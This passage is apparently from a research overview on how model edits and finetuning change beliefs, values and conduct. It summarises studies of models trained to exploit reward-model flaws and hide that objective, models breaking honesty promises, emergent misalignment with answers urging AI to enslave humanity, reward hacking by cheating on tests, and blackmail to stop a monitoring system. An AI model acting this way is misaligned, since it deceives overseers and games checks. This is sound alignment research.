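Exchange rates can also vary without any edit, so a fourfold rise may be less significant than it sounds. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same pairs of outcomes in five contexts. In four of them, the model was supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in the fifth it had no such task. The models ranked the 50 outcomes in much the same order each time, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates were far less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This factor was 1.89 for money and human lives, and above about 5 for a quarter of the pairs.

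These factors compare the two most extreme of five contexts, and the typical difference between any two was smaller, at 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also computed their rates from fitted scores instead of varying a cost, so the figures are only a rough guide to the variation in Maya's case. But they rule out measuring the rate once before the edit and once after it in a different context. The researcher should use the same set of contexts both times:

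| Context | C₅₀ before | C₅₀ after a general change | C₅₀ after a change in one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | £1,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| News article | £800 | £3,200 | £900 |
| School essay | £600 | £2,500 | £600 |
| Reddit post | £1,300 | £5,000 | £1,200 |
| Video script | £1,600 | £6,500 | £1,700 |

Before the edit, the rates differ by a factor of 2.7. After the general change, each rate is about four times what it was in the same context, which ordinary variation between contexts can't explain. In the last column, the edit has worked only on the bare question. A developer who tested only that question would see the same fourfold rise in both cases.

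#### Checking that honesty is what changed

A rate compares two goods, so the rise from £1,000 to £4,000 could also mean that the model now gives money less weight. Comparing money with a third good can show whether it does. Suppose that before the edit, the model's answer is that Maya should pay up to £40 to save the client an hour of paperwork. If the answer is still £40 afterwards, money has kept its value relative to the client's time, and honesty has probably gained weight. If the answer is now £160, money has lost value relative to both honesty and the client's time.

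The researcher can then compare honesty with time directly, by stipulating that a confession would cost Maya nothing but give the client several hours of paperwork. Before the edit, the two rates imply that honesty is worth

$$\frac{£1{,}000}{£40 \text{ per hour}} = 25 \text{ hours}$$

of the client's time. After the edit, if an hour is still worth £40, the figure should be 100 hours. A model that still switched at 25 hours would have changed its answers to questions about money without changing how it weighs honesty in general. It would also have inconsistent preferences, because it would value honesty at 100 hours when the comparison goes through money and at 25 when it doesn't. The test thus includes a kind of propagation, with an expected answer that comes from the model's own rates and not from a researcher's view of how much honesty is worth.

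The same procedure could determine what CounterMoral's edit of "confessing to a mistake" does. If the model now writes "self-incrimination" but its indifference point in Maya's case hasn't moved, the edit has changed the model's description of confessing without changing the weight it gives to honesty. A lower indifference point would be evidence of a changed attitude, since the case stipulates that the cost is the only penalty Maya has to fear.

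Even a consistent change in these answers might not carry over to what a model does. Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict how language models acted in their games, though behavioural models fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. A developer who wanted a more honest accounting assistant should therefore also measure the trade-off in tasks where correcting the assistant's own mistake has a downside.

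## When beliefs and conduct change together or apart

An edit can change what a model believes, what it does, both or neither. Conduct here means how a model carries out a task or speaks in a conversation. Researchers have studied a case of each outcome:

| | Conduct changes | Conduct stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Belief changes | A model learns which habits of writing earn high scores, and adopts them | A model repeats an implanted claim when asked but ignores it while working |
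| Belief stays the same | A model speaks as Charles Darwin but takes back Darwin's errors when challenged | The edit fails |

GRACE, which changed almost nothing in the tests of Jung and colleagues, is an example of a failed edit.

A belief affects conduct only together with an aim. People who learn that it is raining take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. If a model's conduct stays the same after an edit, the belief may not have changed, or the model may have no aim that makes the belief matter. If its conduct changes, its aims may have changed instead of its beliefs.

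### Beliefs about what earns a reward

Many chat models learn from a reward model, a second model whose scores stand in for human ratings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in those scores and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

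1. Documents: the model trained on the original synthetic documents, which describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for film recommendations, reminders to vote and needless decimal places.
2. Practice: the team sampled several responses to each of many ordinary prompts and counted how many biases each response exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring responses to the lowest-scoring ones, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They used 46 biases for this and removed every example to which any of five others applied.
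3. Concealment: Claude interrogated the model, and the team trained it to prefer answers that hid its objective.

After the practice stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. The practice examples contained nothing about these five, so the model almost certainly learned of them from the documents. Practice seems to have taught it to do what reward models score highly, and the documents supplied the information it needed to do so in new cases.

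When the team instead finetuned the model to imitate high-scoring responses, the habit didn't extend to the held-out biases. This version had been trained on the same documents, so the documents alone weren't enough.

Neither result shows how much of the effect comes from the documents, because the practice stage started from a model already trained on them. One could measure this by training two copies of a model on documents that attribute opposite biases to reward models, then putting both through the same practice. Any consistent difference between the copies would come from the documents.

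Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used pairs of this kind, without a practice stage, to test whether models pursue whatever an automatic grader rewards or what their developers intend. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party rewards, so the copies had no examples of a model's behaviour to imitate. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

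The team did this with an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column converts the rates to the scale that Højmark and colleagues use for their coding tests,

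$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates. Log-odds allow for the fact that a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

The late checkpoint may have learned more from the documents, or it may have given more weight to the grader's preferences. The coding tests, in which the documents described two parties with opposite style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, support the second explanation. As training went on, the gap tended to grow when one party was the grader, but changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership. If later checkpoints simply learned more from documents, both gaps should have grown.

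The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Before training on any of these documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as the copy that learned that the grader rewards completion. A researcher who compared that copy only with the original would have found no effect and might have concluded that the edit had failed. The effect appeared only when that copy was compared with the one that learned the opposite belief.

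Højmark and colleagues also report a case in which an implanted belief did not carry over into conduct. In their early experiments, models often stated the belief only when asked. Even without the document tag and the web pages, recall during tasks stayed low in some environments.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a change in the other direction. Training a model on one kind of bad conduct alters its answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in January 2026. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. They then asked the model questions such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

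According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In one answer, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The questions were chosen to bring out such answers, so the 20% doesn't estimate how often the model would give them in everyday use.

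*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most informative control, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause it. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, but someone who writes it for a security class isn't. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a language model simulates the kinds of people who wrote its training text.

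Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to get money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers to the same questions caused no misalignment. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a number and contains little information about how to be malicious, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

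They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder. Of its 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, including one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the finetuned models suppressed their misalignment. Some reasoning models trained on bad answers wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

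Two later studies support this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that similar features could cause or reverse misalignment in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the text most associated with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a small set of persona directions exists before finetuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout finetuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight updates left it at 26.6%.

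A change of persona may not fully explain emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026) reports that a misaligned model's answers also become less stable when it answers the same question repeatedly in one persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions. The model's activations for each question before the narrow finetuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

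### Playing a character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared emergent misalignment with ordinary role-play. They had models play 15 historical personas and tested them on false claims that the persona would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. A truth probe, retrained for each finetuned model, scored the claims on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The researchers also presented each claim as the model's own earlier statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

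The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, trains the model on a written description of the character and then on self-descriptions.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

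The persona finetuning clearly changed how the model spoke, since it gave its identity in character 98% of the time. The model defended claims that were true both in the persona's time and today 65% of the time, but it seldom defended the persona's errors. It often retracted an error while staying in character, much as an actor playing Darwin would if someone pressed him about the aether. Prompting alone also produced convincing characters with little change in the probe scores.

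The misaligned models were trained on bad medical advice, but their probe scores rose most for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. Since these subjects are unrelated to the medical advice, training on conduct appears to have changed something like belief.

The probe score in the last row covers only those historical statements, but the other two figures seem to cover all 13 categories of claim, because their sample is 390 claims and the team drew 30 from each category. A shift of 0.28 is only about a quarter of the distance from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The probe scores for individual claims correlated only weakly with behaviour, at an average of 0.21 within each persona.

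### Values, persona or outputs

A change in outputs alone doesn't explain emergent misalignment well. If a model had learned only to produce insecure code or bad medical advice, we wouldn't expect it to defend false claims about history or reason from them.

It is also doubtful that the misaligned models acquired a new set of values. The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, though it defended 56% of the false claims that the researchers presented as its own. Values should affect answers more consistently than that. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 benign examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. This easy reversal is not decisive evidence against new values, because 6,000 examples had displaced the model's original good conduct just as easily, and people commonly describe that conduct as the model's values.

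A change of persona fits the most evidence. It explains why the effect is broad, why the apparent purpose of the code matters, and why adding or removing a few directions can turn the misalignment on or off. The probe results suggest that some beliefs change along with the persona, which mostly doesn't happen in ordinary role-play. It would be reasonable to call this a change of values if the persona appeared in every context and weighed its goals consistently. Researchers could check this by measuring exchange rates between goods in several contexts before and after the narrow training.

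### An implanted belief that failed to protect a model

If the effects of narrow training spread because of what the training implies about the author, changing that implication in advance should stop the spread. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to do other harm in simulated situations, such as blackmailing someone to stop the launch of a monitoring system.

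Adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, mostly prevented this. Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents describing how reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The edited model passed belief-depth tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including hostile prompts and debates. It also judged its own cheating more favourably.

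After the same reinforcement learning, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models with no inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five. A permutation test gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. The documents had raised misalignment somewhat before the reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

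They suggest that such documents can add an association but can't easily override one from pretraining. To test this, they wrote documents linking reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't have. Models trained on these documents and then taught to cheat judged actions this way more often, so the documents could affect what later training taught the model.

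Jose and Stastny conclude that the implanted beliefs may be shallow. Alternatively, the model may have held the belief but not recalled it while coding, as happened in the early experiments of Højmark and colleagues. An inoculation prompt appears in every training example, whereas the model has to recall an implanted belief unprompted. Asking the model afterwards to judge its cheating doesn't test whether it recalled the belief while coding, because the question is itself a reminder. The models trained on the documents learned to cheat faster, so the documents did affect their behavior on the coding tasks, though perhaps only by teaching them how to cheat. The experiment used only one model and one set of problems.

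### A corrected answer with a false history

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed a model's activations instead of its weights. Ou recorded the activations that a model forms when it is about to write a haiku about, say, a quark. While the model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou added this recording to its activations:

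$$h \leftarrow h + v_{\text{quark}}$$

Although the text of the request stayed the same, six reasoning models asked to copy it word for word gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 cases, with eight topic pairs per model. In the four models whose haikus Ou could score reliably, 99% of the haikus were about the injected topic. When the prompt also stated the true topic, only 3% were about that topic alone. In the written reasoning, the conflict was often explained as the user's mistake or change of mind.

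Ou also injected instructions, such as one to answer every haiku request with a sonnet. When the user later asked for a haiku, the model wrote one, but its reasoning still described the sonnet as the user's earlier request. The later request corrected the output but apparently left the false belief in place. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one example of each kind of instruction, so they are only an illustration.

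In this example, though, the conduct is consistent with the belief. Someone who wrongly remembered a request for a sonnet would still write a haiku if the user then asked for a haiku. After the new request, a haiku is appropriate whichever belief the model holds about the earlier one, so it is no longer evidence of what the model believes.

The written reasoning is also weak evidence, because it is part of the model's output. Sutradhar and Roger point out that stated reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer. Here, the conversation already contained the model's sonnet, and a model that no longer held the injected belief might infer from the sonnet that the user had asked for one. Giving the same conversation to a model without the injection would test this.

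### Four comparisons

A direct question shows whether the model can state the claim, but it is a poor test of conduct, and a model may also hide what it knows. After the concealment stage, Sheshadri and colleagues' model almost never revealed its objective, even to an interrogator who knew the secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with concerning behaviours that the models don't admit to when asked. Ou found that a model can also state something without acting on it. When a warning led a model to mention the true topic while repeating its request, its haiku still didn't follow that topic in 92% of cases.

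Testing a model in contexts it wasn't trained on shows how far a change extends beyond the training examples. The five held-out biases provide such tests, as do Betley and colleagues' questions. Without those questions, the finetuned GPT-4o would have seemed only to write bad code. A wide effect doesn't identify its cause, because a new belief, a new aim or a new persona can each change behavior beyond the training examples.

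Choices with consequences help to separate beliefs from aims if the old and new beliefs favour different actions. Researchers should implant opposite beliefs in two copies of the model, as in the test with the promise, and check that each copy can state its belief when asked. If both can but they still act alike, the belief doesn't affect that choice. The stakes are usually simulated, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised the conflict as a test and answered accordingly. Conduct can also change without a deep belief. Sutradhar and Roger found little benefit from implanting beliefs for safety tests of small models, which often already acted on false facts given in an ordinary prompt.

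An internal readout can reveal a difference that does not appear in the model's answers, as the truth probes did for role-play. But the readout has to measure something that affects the model's behaviour. In Ou's experiments, the edited models attended to the true topic two to three times as much as normal, which could suggest that they were still following the request. When Ou blocked that attention, every answer was still about the injected topic. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active both when their model exploited biases and when it read the documents about those biases. Testing whether the model relies on that feature would require suppressing it and checking whether the film recommendations stopped.
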